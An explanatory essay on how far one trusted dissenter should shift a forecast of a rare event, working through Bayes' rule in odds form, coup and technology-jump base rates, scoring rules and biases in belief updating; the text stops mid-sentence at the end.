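# How far one trusted dissenter should move a forecast of a rare, sudden event

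## The problem, the terms and one running example

One of the harder problems in forecasting research is disagreement about very rare events. Suppose an analyst asks ten forecasters how likely it is that a coup will topple a country's government within the next twelve months. Nine say 1%. The tenth, whom the analyst already had good reason to trust, says 30%. The analyst has to give a single probability. By staying at 1%, the analyst may ignore the only useful warning, but moving to 30% would mean trusting one forecaster over the nine others.

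The *consensus* is the forecast, or narrow range of forecasts, that most of a group gives. Here, nine forecasters give the consensus and the tenth is the *dissenter*. The example is imaginary, and its round numbers make it easy to see how much each later choice changes the answer.

### What a forecast of 1% means

A coup will either happen in the coming year or not, so a single outcome can't show that 1% was the right figure. We can instead check a forecaster's *calibration*, the agreement between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in a hundred of the events they put at 1% will happen. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, rank weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated groups, and attribute this to explicit predictions and quick, clear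 feedback. People who forecast coups get very little feedback. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of a hundred unrelated events, there is still a 37% chance that none of them will happen.

A figure like 1% usually comes from the *base rate*, which is how often events of this kind have happened in comparable cases over a comparable time. If similar countries have had one coup per hundred years of government, the base rate is 1% a year, and the nine may be repeating it. Not everyone accepts that a base rate always exists. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) treats some of the most important risks, such as a war with North Korea, as having no set of comparable cases. It also reports the reply that every event is unique in some way and that it all depends on how one draws the comparison.

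The length of time matters as much as the choice of cases. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a steady 1% a year compounds to 63.4% over a century if the years are independent. Over thirty years it compounds to 26%, so someone who says "1% this year" and someone who says "30% within a generation" hardly disagree. In the running case, all ten forecasters answer the same question with the same deadline, so their disagreement is real.

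### Bayes' rule in odds form

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Odds are handy because they turn Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, into one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable the evidence is if the event is coming as if it is not. Here the evidence is that the dissenter has said 30%. Suppose the analyst starts from the consensus of 1% and thinks this warning is three times as probable if a coup is coming as if one is not. The odds rise from 1/99 to 3/99, and the probability becomes 3/(3 + 99), or about 2.9%. With a ratio of 10, the probability is 10/(10 + 99), or about 9.2%.

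People tend to expect a ratio of 10 to raise a probability more than it does. In *Prediction and Odds* (2022), an introductory probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the eye symptoms of Marfan's syndrome have a ratio of 10. Only one person in 15,000 has the disease, so a patient with the symptoms has only a 0.07% chance of having it. A second sign, with a ratio of 9, raises the chance to 0.6%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* distinguishes incremental evidence, which is how far a finding moves a probability, from total evidence, which is how strong the case is once all the evidence is counted. A move from 1% to 9.2% is large, but the coup remains unlikely.

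Ratios can be multiplied together, as in the Marfan's example, only when the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the event is coming. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes several medical tests whose false positives tend to occur together. A patient who treats each positive as fresh evidence will become too confident of having the disease. An analyst who hears one rumour from three people makes the same mistake by counting it three times.

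An analyst who simply copies the dissenter's 30% raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42, and so treats the warning as evidence of 42:1. To see how good a forecaster that implies, suppose a thousand country-years contain ten coups. The nine say 1% every time. The dissenter says 30% in twenty of the country-years, six of which have a coup, and 0.4% in the other 980, which have the remaining four. Both the nine and the dissenter are perfectly calibrated. But the dissenter has warned of six of the ten coups (60%) and given a false alarm in only 14 of the 990 country-years without one (1.4%), a ratio of roughly 42:1. If the analyst believes that the dissenter is that good and that the nine know nothing beyond the base rate, 30% is the right forecast, and if the dissenter's record is weaker, the right forecast is lower.

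### Why extrapolation fails on sudden events

A coup is rare, in that few comparable countries have one in a given year. It is also *discontinuous*, meaning that it breaks suddenly from the existing trend or order, so nobody would predict it by extending the recent past. An event can be rare without being discontinuous. In Tetlock's long-range study, experts made forecasts in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and about which states would acquire nuclear weapons. Such changes are rare, but they happen slowly and have known antecedents. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting new borders.

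On most questions, it is hard to beat a forecast that the recent past will continue. Gardner and Tetlock summarise an earlier study by Tetlock in which some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions, and the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. For coups, such a rule predicts every year that there will be no coup, and it is right 99 times in 100. The year it gets wrong is the one that matters most, and a long run of correct forecasts doesn't help forecasters predict when that year will come.

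The Arab uprisings of 2011 show how hard it is to predict when a sudden event will happen. According to James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, analysts had often said that the forces behind the unrest were present in Tunisia, Egypt and elsewhere. But those forces had been there for years, even decades, before one Tunisian fruit seller's suicidal protest set off the revolts. *The Economist*'s published forecast for 2011 contained no hint of the revolts. A base rate does a little better than extrapolation, since it gives a 1% chance where extrapolation gives none. But it gives the same 1% in the year before a coup as in any other year, so anything the dissenter can add is most likely about timing.

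### What "trusted" has to mean

A dissenter counts as *trusted* only if the analyst judged them credible before the warning, on grounds other than the warning itself. This condition can greatly change the probability of a false alarm. Gardner and Tetlock observe that if enough pundits make enough predictions, a few will be right by chance. Suppose that a hundred respectable commentators each have a 2% chance of sounding a false alarm in a quiet year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is 87%, compared with 2% for one particular person picked in advance.

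If an analyst hears an alarming forecast and only then discovers that its author has an impressive career, the forecast is weak evidence of a coup, because somebody impressive gives such a warning in 87% of quiet years. Even if such a warning were certain to come before every coup, the likelihood ratio would be no more than about 1.15, and the consensus probability would rise from 1% to less than 1.2%.

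The analyst also risks counting the warning twice. If a dissenter sends a brilliant memo with their 30% forecast, the memo may be good evidence that a coup is coming. The analyst should weigh it once, as an argument, and not use it again as a reason to trust the dissenter.

### Two ways to score a forecast

A forecaster's past scores are part of the reason to trust them, and for rare events the choice of score makes a large difference. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

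Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Not every plausible rule is proper. Neyman considers one in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes there is a 70% chance of sun gets a better expected score by claiming 100%.

| Forecast | Brier, no coup | Brier, coup | Logarithmic, no coup | Logarithmic, coup |
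|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 | −0.105 | −2.30 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.490 | −0.357 | −1.20 |

In a year without a coup, the Brier score hardly separates forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, since all three score within 0.01 of perfect. Even in a year with a coup, the scores for 0.1% and 1% differ by less than 0.02. On the logarithmic score, each tenfold cut in the forecast lowers the score by another 2.3 points if a coup happens, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity.

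If the true chance is 1%, forecasting 0.1% instead worsens a forecaster's Brier score by 0.00008 per question on average. Forecasting 10% worsens it by 0.0081, a hundred times as much. On the logarithmic score, the average penalties for the same two errors are 0.014 and 0.071, a ratio of about five. So a forecaster aiming for a good Brier score has almost no reason to find out whether a tiny forecast should be ten times larger.

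Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, takes the complaint further. For an event with a true probability of 10%, a forecast of 0% earns a better average Brier score than a forecast of 25%, even though the first rules out something that happens fairly often. Jewson wants meteorologists to replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, usually the logarithmic score. That goes too far as a general rule, because a proper score guarantees only that the true probability beats every other forecast on average. How two wrong forecasts should rank depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. According to *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. For coups, the dangerous mistake is overconfidence that nothing will happen, so the logarithmic score is the better guide. Its drawback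 is that one surprise can outweigh a long and otherwise respectable record.

### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence on individual forecasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team under the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It competed against other university teams in a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Mellers and colleagues count over 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, and their team won every year. Each season it called its most accurate 2% of forecasters *superforecasters*. A review on the blog Slate Star Codex points out that this cut-off on a continuous scale doesn't mark out a separate kind of forecaster, but about 70% of one year's superforecasters kept the status the next year, far more than luck would explain. The tournament provides less evidence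 about rare events. Most questions looked between a month and a year ahead, and a superforecaster told Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, that the organisers chose questions with sensible answers between 10% and 90%. They used a version of the Brier score that Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy*, define on a scale from 0 to 2, so its figures are double those in the table above. Scores on ordinary questions also can't be compared with scores on rare ones. On the table's scale, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives superforecasters 0.086. If 1% of the events in a set of questions happen, a person with no skill who answers 1% to every question gets a better score, 0.0099.

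### The order of the steps

The analyst first settles the starting probability, because the same 42-to-1 warning that lifts 1% to 30% would lift 0.1% only to about 4%. The next step is to estimate the likelihood ratio by examining the dissenter's past record for their hit rate (how often they warn before real events) and false-alarm rate (how often they warn when no event follows). Then the analyst has to find out whether the other nine disagree because they haven't seen the dissenter's evidence or because they have seen it and thought little of it. It makes sense to pick a pooling rule, a fixed formula for turning ten forecasts into one, only after these steps, and then to ask whether the result should be more extreme or give the minority more weight. The analyst can check the method against past lone warnings, both right and wrong, and against recent ones about AI. The last step is to act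 on the forecast and keep revising it as the twelve months pass.

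## How likely the event was before anyone warned

A likelihood ratio of 10 raises a starting probability of 0.1% to about 1%, and a starting probability of 5% to about 34%. In the running case, the nine forecasters' consensus of 1% lies between those two starting probabilities, but nothing so far shows that they chose it well. The analyst can check it against the record of past coups.

### Coups

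Powell and Thyne (2011) published a now-standard list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, and they still update it. They define a coup as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, analysed the list as it stood in September 2023. The list then held 491 coup attempts in 97 countries since 1950, of which 49.8% had succeeded. Attempts fell from an average of 12 a year in the 1960s to 3 a year in the 2010s, then rose, with 15 between 2020 and September 2023. Across the 192 countries in the paper's sample, that is a rate of 1.6% per country per year in the 2010s and 2.1% since 2020. If half of all attempts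 succeed, the average country had about a 1% chance a year of losing its government to a coup in the early 2020s, which matches what the nine say.

Coups have not become less common since. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) counts two successful coups, in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and a failed attempt in Benin within eight weeks in late 2025. On the dataset's web page, Powell has added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced further updates that will substantially revise the data. It therefore helps to record which version a base rate comes from.

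Few countries face the average risk, though. About 80% of those that have had one coup have had more. The Conversation's *Mali celebrates after president's ouster, but there are few good coups* puts the average at five failed or successful coups over 70 years for a country that has had any. That is about 7% a year, but it includes the first coup, which put the country in this group. Cebotari and colleagues found that the risk drops significantly only after some 23 years without a coup. In Niger, soldiers took power in 2023, and three years later other soldiers fought them for several hours in the capital, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

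The IMF paper also allows a rough estimate of how much coup risk differs between countries. Its statistical model ranked countries by their average coup risk for 2020–22, and the top 25 included nine of the ten countries that had coups between 2020 and September 2023. This implies a yearly chance of a coup attempt of about 11% for a country in the top 25 and less than 0.2% for one of the other 167. Halving both figures to exclude failed attempts gives about 6% and 0.1%.

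The true gap is probably smaller, because the model's forecasts for 2021 and 2022 used data from the year before, so a coup in 2020 helped push a country up the ranking. But the upper figure looks about right, because Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* gave Burundi, the country at most risk, a 12% chance of a coup attempt that year.

| The analyst's country | Chance of a successful coup in a year | After a warning with a ratio of 10 |
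|---|---|---|
| Outside the 25 at most risk | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average | 1% | 9% |
| Among the 25 at most risk | 6% | 39% |

The starting probability depends less on the choice of dataset than on the choice of countries. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which also counts attempts by people outside the elite, lists 472 successful coups from 1945 to early 2026, along with 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* uses another database, which lists 299 successes in 601 attempts since 1946. The two datasets average 5.8 and 3.7 successes a year, compared with 3.3 on Powell and Thyne's list. Switching datasets could nearly double the starting probability, whereas moving from a low-risk country to a high-risk one multiplies it by about 60.

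### When the president is the plotter

Suppose the dissenter warns that a president may send troops into parliament to stay in power. Political scientists call this a *self-coup*. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes it because nobody is trying to remove the chief executive. Their list therefore can't supply a base rate for self-coups, and the absence of self-coups from the list doesn't mean the rate is zero.

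In Asia Times, the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including the South Korean president's in December 2024. A third of the attempts came in the past decade, and more than four in five succeeded. The world has about 90 democracies, so 15 attempts in ten years is a rate of 1.7% per democracy per year.

Chin and Wright add that self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies, so 1.7% is too high for a stable one. Suppose there are 40 such countries, and that they had only two attempts in the decade: the South Korean one and Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 US election, which Chin and Wright include. The rate is then 0.5% a year. This figure is uncertain because it rests on two events, on a judgement about which democracies count as stable, and on an unsettled definition of a self-coup.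 *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 self-coups by national leaders of every kind between 1950 and 2022, and reports significant discrepancies among the existing datasets.

Self-coups by elected leaders are a better comparison for this president than military coups, about 92% of which took place under autocracies. A forecaster who looked up only military coups might start at 0.1%, which would be five times too low if self-coups counted. But the question in the running case is whether a coup will topple the government, and a successful self-coup leaves the president in charge, so the figure shouldn't rise at all.

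### Jumps in technology

To study how often technology jumps, the research group AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now at 800. It has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the *discontinuity* is 95 years.

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), AI Impacts collected inventions that might have caused a jump in progress, such as the cotton gin and the telegraph. The researchers found historical data on related measures, calculated the earlier rate of progress, and compared each new data point with the level expected at that rate. They called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point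 plainly broke from it.

Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. There were 88 such jumps; 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, though they weren't clearly an advance in cost-effectiveness. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update on the same research, also counts ten events, but 37 trends instead of 38.

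On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large and robust jump. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. There are other reasons for caution:

- The result can depend on the curve. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more if the researchers extrapolate in the usual way, with straight lines or exponentials, and none if they fit a hyperbola.
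- Measures of a single feature, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend. Measures closer to what a product is for had 0.3. A forecast about how useful a technology will be should therefore start lower.
- Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, for which the researchers had only two years of earlier data.

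The base rate also depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. Large and robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. If a measure of AI ability gets ten new data points in a year, that implies a 13% chance of a jump, over a hundred times the yearly figure. Neither rate applies well to AI. The yearly rate comes largely from slow fields such as bridge-building. The rate per data point comes from records that often stood for years, which made a large jump more likely when a new record was set.

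A chance of 0.1% a year is a defensible starting estimate for a single named measure, but forecasters often ask about "a jump in AI" without naming one. If a jump on any of twenty independent measures would count, the chance rises to about 2% a year. The definition also doesn't work well for tests with a maximum score, which limits how large a jump can be. If models have been gaining ten percentage points a year, even a jump from zero to full marks equals only ten years of progress.

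### Crises at AI laboratories

Other people have already counted coups and inventions, but an analyst studying crises at AI laboratories will probably have to define the event and list the cases. One workable definition is that a laboratory's chief executive leaves, or its board dismisses them, without a succession plan announced at least a month earlier. Eleven well-known developers of large AI models had five such episodes in total from 2021 through 2024.

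| Date | Laboratory | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI | The board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within a week |
| March 2024 | Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman left for Microsoft with most of the staff |
| March 2024 | Stability AI | Emad Mostaque resigned |
| June 2024 | Adept | David Luan left for Amazon |
| August 2024 | Character.AI | Noam Shazeer left for Google |

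With so few events, a simple way to estimate the rate is

rate = (number of events + ½) ÷ laboratory-years

where a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. The added half keeps the rate above zero when nothing has happened yet, since a few quiet years can't prove that a crisis is impossible.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had one crisis in 12 laboratory-years. Adding half a crisis to the count gives a rate of 1.5/12, or 0.125 a year, which means about a 12% chance of a crisis at a given laboratory in a given year. If crises occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% range is 1% to 32%. All eleven developers (the five in the table, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Cohere, Mistral and xAI) had five crises in about 37 laboratory-years, which gives a 14% chance, with a range of 5% to 26%.

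The longer list has a narrower range, but it isn't clearly better. In three of its five crises, a much larger company hired away the head of a small one, which is weak evidence about what might happen at Google DeepMind. Four of the five also happened within six months of one another, so they may not have been independent. If they weren't, the true range is wider.

The shorter list is easy to update. Two more years without a crisis at the three laboratories would add six laboratory-years and lower the chance to 8%, while one crisis in that time would put it at 13%. An analyst who is more worried about security breaches or halted training runs needs a separate list for those.

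Under this definition, a consensus of 1% for a crisis at one of the three laboratories within a year looks too low, unless the forecasters know something reassuring about that laboratory. Much weaker evidence would also justify a dissenter's 30%, because raising a forecast from 12% to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 42 when starting from 1%.

### Narrow and broad reference classes

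A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A broad class, such as all countries, contains many events, but most of the cases may be unlike the one in question. A narrow class is more relevant but contains few events, and adding enough conditions leaves only one case.

An analyst can combine the two rates by treating the broad rate as extra years of data. Suppose the country in the running case has had one successful coup in the past 20 years. Its own record gives a rate of 1.5/20, or 7.5% a year. Adding 50 imaginary years at the broad rate of 1%, which contain half a coup, gives 1.5/70, or 2.1%. Adding only ten imaginary years gives 1.1/30, or 3.7%.

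The number of imaginary years should be large if the members of the broad class resemble one another and small if they differ a lot. Countries differ enormously in their risk of a coup, so ten years is more sensible here than fifty. A better solution is to use a narrower class that still has plenty of events but whose members have more in common, such as poor countries with a coup in the past two decades. Type of government is also useful for narrowing the class. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* finds that regimes mixing democratic and autocratic features are disproportionately vulnerable.

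Cebotari and colleagues report that 65.4% of coups followed a coup in an adjacent country within the previous five years. This figure doesn't help an analyst choose a reference class, because it covers only the years in which coups happened. Plenty of quiet years must also have followed a coup next door, and without knowing how many, the analyst can't tell how much a neighbour's coup raises the risk.

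It is best to choose the reference class before hearing the dissenter's estimate, because an analyst who already likes or dislikes the warning can find a respectable class to support that view. The base rates in the coup table range from 0.1% to 6%, a factor of more than 60 in the odds. That is a larger gap than the factor of 42 between the dissenter and the other nine.

### The exact question and deadline

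Small changes in wording can change the base rate a lot. August's fighting in Niger would count in a base rate for coup attempts but not in one for governments that fall. It is unclear whether OpenAI in 2023 had "a crisis that removes the chief executive", because Altman was back within a week. Under a rule like Powell and Thyne's, which counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for seven days, the board's move would count as a failure.

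Forecasters can make arithmetic mistakes when they adjust a yearly rate to fit a question's deadline. One forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform, started from a historical average of 1.65 successful coups a year, which gives an 81% chance of at least one in a year. As a first approach, the forecaster halved this to about 40% for a six-month question. But halving the period halves the average number of coups, to 0.825, which gives a chance of at least one of 1 − e^(−0.825), or 56%. For a single country with a 1% chance per year, halving the probability is almost exactly right.

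### Counting the same evidence twice

A dissenter's warning often rests partly on facts that everyone knows. Suppose the country had a failed coup last year. Because of it, the analyst raises the starting probability from 1%, the figure for an average country, to 6%, the figure for a country at high risk. The failed coup is also one of the reasons the dissenter's forecast is 30%. If the analyst now multiplies the odds by the full strength of the warning, he or she counts the failed coup twice.

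Counting a country's high risk twice can cause a large error. Suppose that the dissenter's warnings have a likelihood ratio of 10 across all countries, and that the dissenter only warns about countries in the high-risk group. Starting from 1%, a warning raises the probability to 9.2%, which already reflects the country's high risk. If the analyst instead starts from the high-risk group's rate of 6%, the answer should still be 9.2%, so the warning's likelihood ratio within that group is only 1.6. Using the full 10 would count the high risk again and give 39%.

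The analyst can avoid this by listing the facts used to set the starting probability, then estimating how much more often the dissenter warns before a coup than in quiet years, counting only countries where those facts hold. If the dissenter's warnings depend only on recent coups, that ratio is 1 within the high-risk group, and the forecast stays at 6%.

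## Turning a warning into a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a warning is the dissenter's hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate. Suppose the dissenter warns before 40% of coups (the hit rate) and in 5% of years without one (the false-alarm rate). A warning is then eight times as probable in a year with a coup, and it raises the analyst's forecast from 1% to 7.5%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. In a thousand country-years with ten coups, this dissenter warns of four coups and gives about 50 false alarms in the other 990 country-years, so about one warning in 13 comes before a coup. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, there would be about ten false alarms, the likelihood ratio would be 40 and the forecast would rise to 29%. If the rate were 20%, there would be 198 false alarms, the ratio would be 2 and the forecast would rise only to about 2%.

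| False-alarm rate | Forecast if hit rate is 20% | Forecast if hit rate is 40% | Forecast if hit rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 29% | 45% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

Doubling the hit rate and halving the false-alarm rate have the same effect on the ratio, but the hit rate can't exceed 100%. A dissenter who warns of 40% of coups can therefore improve the ratio by a factor of at most 2.5 by catching more of them. Someone who never misses a coup but gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet years has a ratio of only 20. The false-alarm rate can keep falling towards zero, so very high ratios nearly always come from people who rarely warn.

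The false-alarm rate is also the number that analysts are least likely to know. After a surprise, investigators go back to see who warned of it, but nobody checks for warnings in a year when nothing happened. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, reviews five postmortems of American intelligence and observes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of successful warnings. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm because it prevented the event, as when the government hears of a plot and arrests the officers in time.

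Both rates must cover the same length of time as the question. If the months are independent, someone who gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet months gives at least one in 46% of quiet years. An analyst who used the monthly 5% in a one-year calculation would greatly overrate the warning.

### When the dissenter gives a number

An alarm such as "a coup is coming" has to be interpreted with the two rates. A dissenter who says 30% has told the analyst more, because that number combines what the dissenter believed earlier with what they have since learned. Running Bayes' rule backwards separates the two:

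implied likelihood ratio = dissenter's odds now ÷ dissenter's odds before the new evidence

Four dissenters all put the probability at 30% today. The table shows how far each should move the forecast of an analyst who starts at 1% and accepts that dissenter's reading of the new evidence.

| Dissenter's earlier forecast | Implied ratio | Analyst's new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 428 | 81% |
| 1% | 42 | 30% |
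| 6% | 6.7 | 6.4% |
| 10% | 3.9 | 3.8% |

The dissenter's current odds should be divided by the dissenter's own starting odds, but an analyst can easily use his or her own starting odds instead. Suppose the dissenter, now at 30%, started at 10% after comparing the country with others that had recent coups, while the analyst started at 1%, the average for all countries. The correct ratio is 3.9, but dividing by the analyst's starting odds gives 42. Most of that 42 comes from their disagreement about base rates, not from new evidence. If the dissenter had started at 0.1%, an analyst who simply adopted the dissenter's 30% would move too little.

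The analyst should ask what the dissenter would have said a month ago and what has changed since. Someone who has said 30% for three years and has learned nothing new has an implied likelihood ratio of 1. Their high starting figure may still deserve attention. If it rests on facts the analyst didn't know, the analyst should count those facts as evidence, but only once. If it rests on a different reference class, they need to settle which class is better before they discuss the news.

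An implied ratio is only the dissenter's own opinion of how strong the evidence is, but we can check it against their hit and false-alarm rates. With a hit rate of 40%, a ratio of 42 requires a false-alarm rate below 1%, or less than one false alarm per century of quiet years. Few people have made enough forecasts to demonstrate a rate that low.

### "A serious possibility"

Many warnings contain no number at all. The best-known account of the trouble this causes comes from Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. (*Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a collection published by the agency, also holds Kent responsible for the board's mistaken 1962 estimate on Soviet missiles in Cuba.)

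In March 1951 an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

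For an analyst who starts from 1%, a forecast of 20% implies a likelihood ratio of 25 and a forecast of 80% implies a ratio of 396. The phrase therefore leaves the strength of the warning uncertain by a factor of 16, even among people who had worked on the same document.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of probability. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points; "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. Kent wanted writers to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. On that usage, a dissenter who says only that a coup is possible has given the analyst no reason to change the forecast.

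The chart never became compulsory, and it would not have helped much with rare events. The nine forecasters' 1% falls below its lowest range, so the closest phrase is "almost certainly not", while the dissenter's 30% becomes "probably not". A reader would learn from both phrases that the event is unlikely, but not that the odds differ by a factor of 42. Kent noticed part of this problem. He remarked in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that "improbable" makes it sound negligible.

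In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's, Wark surveyed how people understood such words. They generally agreed on "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed widely about much of the rest. People who study unlikely events rarely use "probable", so the words they need are often the ones readers disagree about. If the dissenter can still be reached, the analyst should ask for a number. For an old document, calculating the result at both ends of the word's plausible range is safer than guessing the middle.

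### How people misjudge the strength of evidence

Analysts who rely on intuition instead of arithmetic tend to make predictable errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people the suit of a card from one of two decks, which a computer had picked at random. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds. Participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the likelihood ratio from about 1.02 to 20 by changing the mix of suits.

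Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but the size of the move depended too little on the evidence. The researchers measured strength as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On that scale, people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. This curve fits the results:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

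According to the curve, people treat a ratio of 1.1 as 1.16, 8 as 4.6 and 20 as 7.6. They switch from overreacting to underreacting at a ratio of about 1.8. Earlier experiments mostly found underreaction, possibly because of the evidence they used. In a survey of 21 earlier papers, no experiment with a single signal of this kind used a ratio below 1.5.

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way the evidence points but only roughly how strong it is, so they pull their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value. Consistent with this, the effect was larger among people who had less practice at the task or did worse on a short reasoning test. It also appeared outside the card game. When 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each shot, they gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds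 of it. Prices in sports betting and stock-index options also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end.

None of the card experiments used a starting probability below 25%, so they may be a poor guide to coups. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2025) studied a situation closer to a coup. Thirty people watched sequences of ten balls, each sequence starting with a mostly red urn. Before each draw, there was a known chance of 1%, 5% or 10% of a permanent switch to a mostly blue urn. On average, people behaved as if the 1% chance were 3.7%. They treated a blue ball with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if its ratio were 2, and one with a ratio of 9 as if it were 3.5.

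Someone with those average biases would underrate the evidence but can still overestimate a small chance, because they start too high. The card experiments would not suggest this result. One blue ball with a ratio of 9 should raise a 1% chance to 8.3%, but this person would say about 12%. With a ratio of 1.5, they would say 7% when the right answer is 1.5%.

It is less certain whether people overreact or underreact overall than when they do each. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Massey and Wu tested 40 people on an earlier version of the task, with switching chances from 2% to 20%, and found underreaction in 11 of 12 conditions. In both studies, though, people tended to overreact when change was unlikely and the signals were noisy, and to underreact when change was likely and the signals were clear. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*: people respond mainly to the signal and too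 little to the process that produced it. For the analyst, the signal is a striking forecast of 30%, and the process includes how rarely coups happen and how often this person gives false alarms.

Massey and Wu illustrate the idea with a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, though nobody knows which side. Four heads in five tosses give a likelihood ratio of about 13 for a bias towards heads, while 32 heads in 60 give about 30, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Yet people find the shorter run more convincing. A dramatic memo can likewise impress people more than a long series of small, dull signs that together are better evidence.

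How people react to evidence also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when inferring a hidden fact and overreacted when forecasting a future outcome. An analyst might therefore be too slow to conclude that officers are plotting and too quick to predict that the government will fall. Surveys of economic forecasters also show mostly overreaction, and Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report that it is more common at longer horizons.

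A vague rumour about a coup that may be months away has most of the features associated with overreaction, but analysts may well react too little to a detailed warning from someone who almost never gives one. It therefore helps to write down a hit rate and a false-alarm rate before considering how worrying the warning feels.

### Treating an expert's opinion as data

The calculations above belong to a tradition in decision theory that goes back to the 1960s. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, considers a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, asks several experts for their probabilities and has to turn the answers into one distribution. One solution is to treat each answer as an observation, much like a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. For the running case, the ratio is

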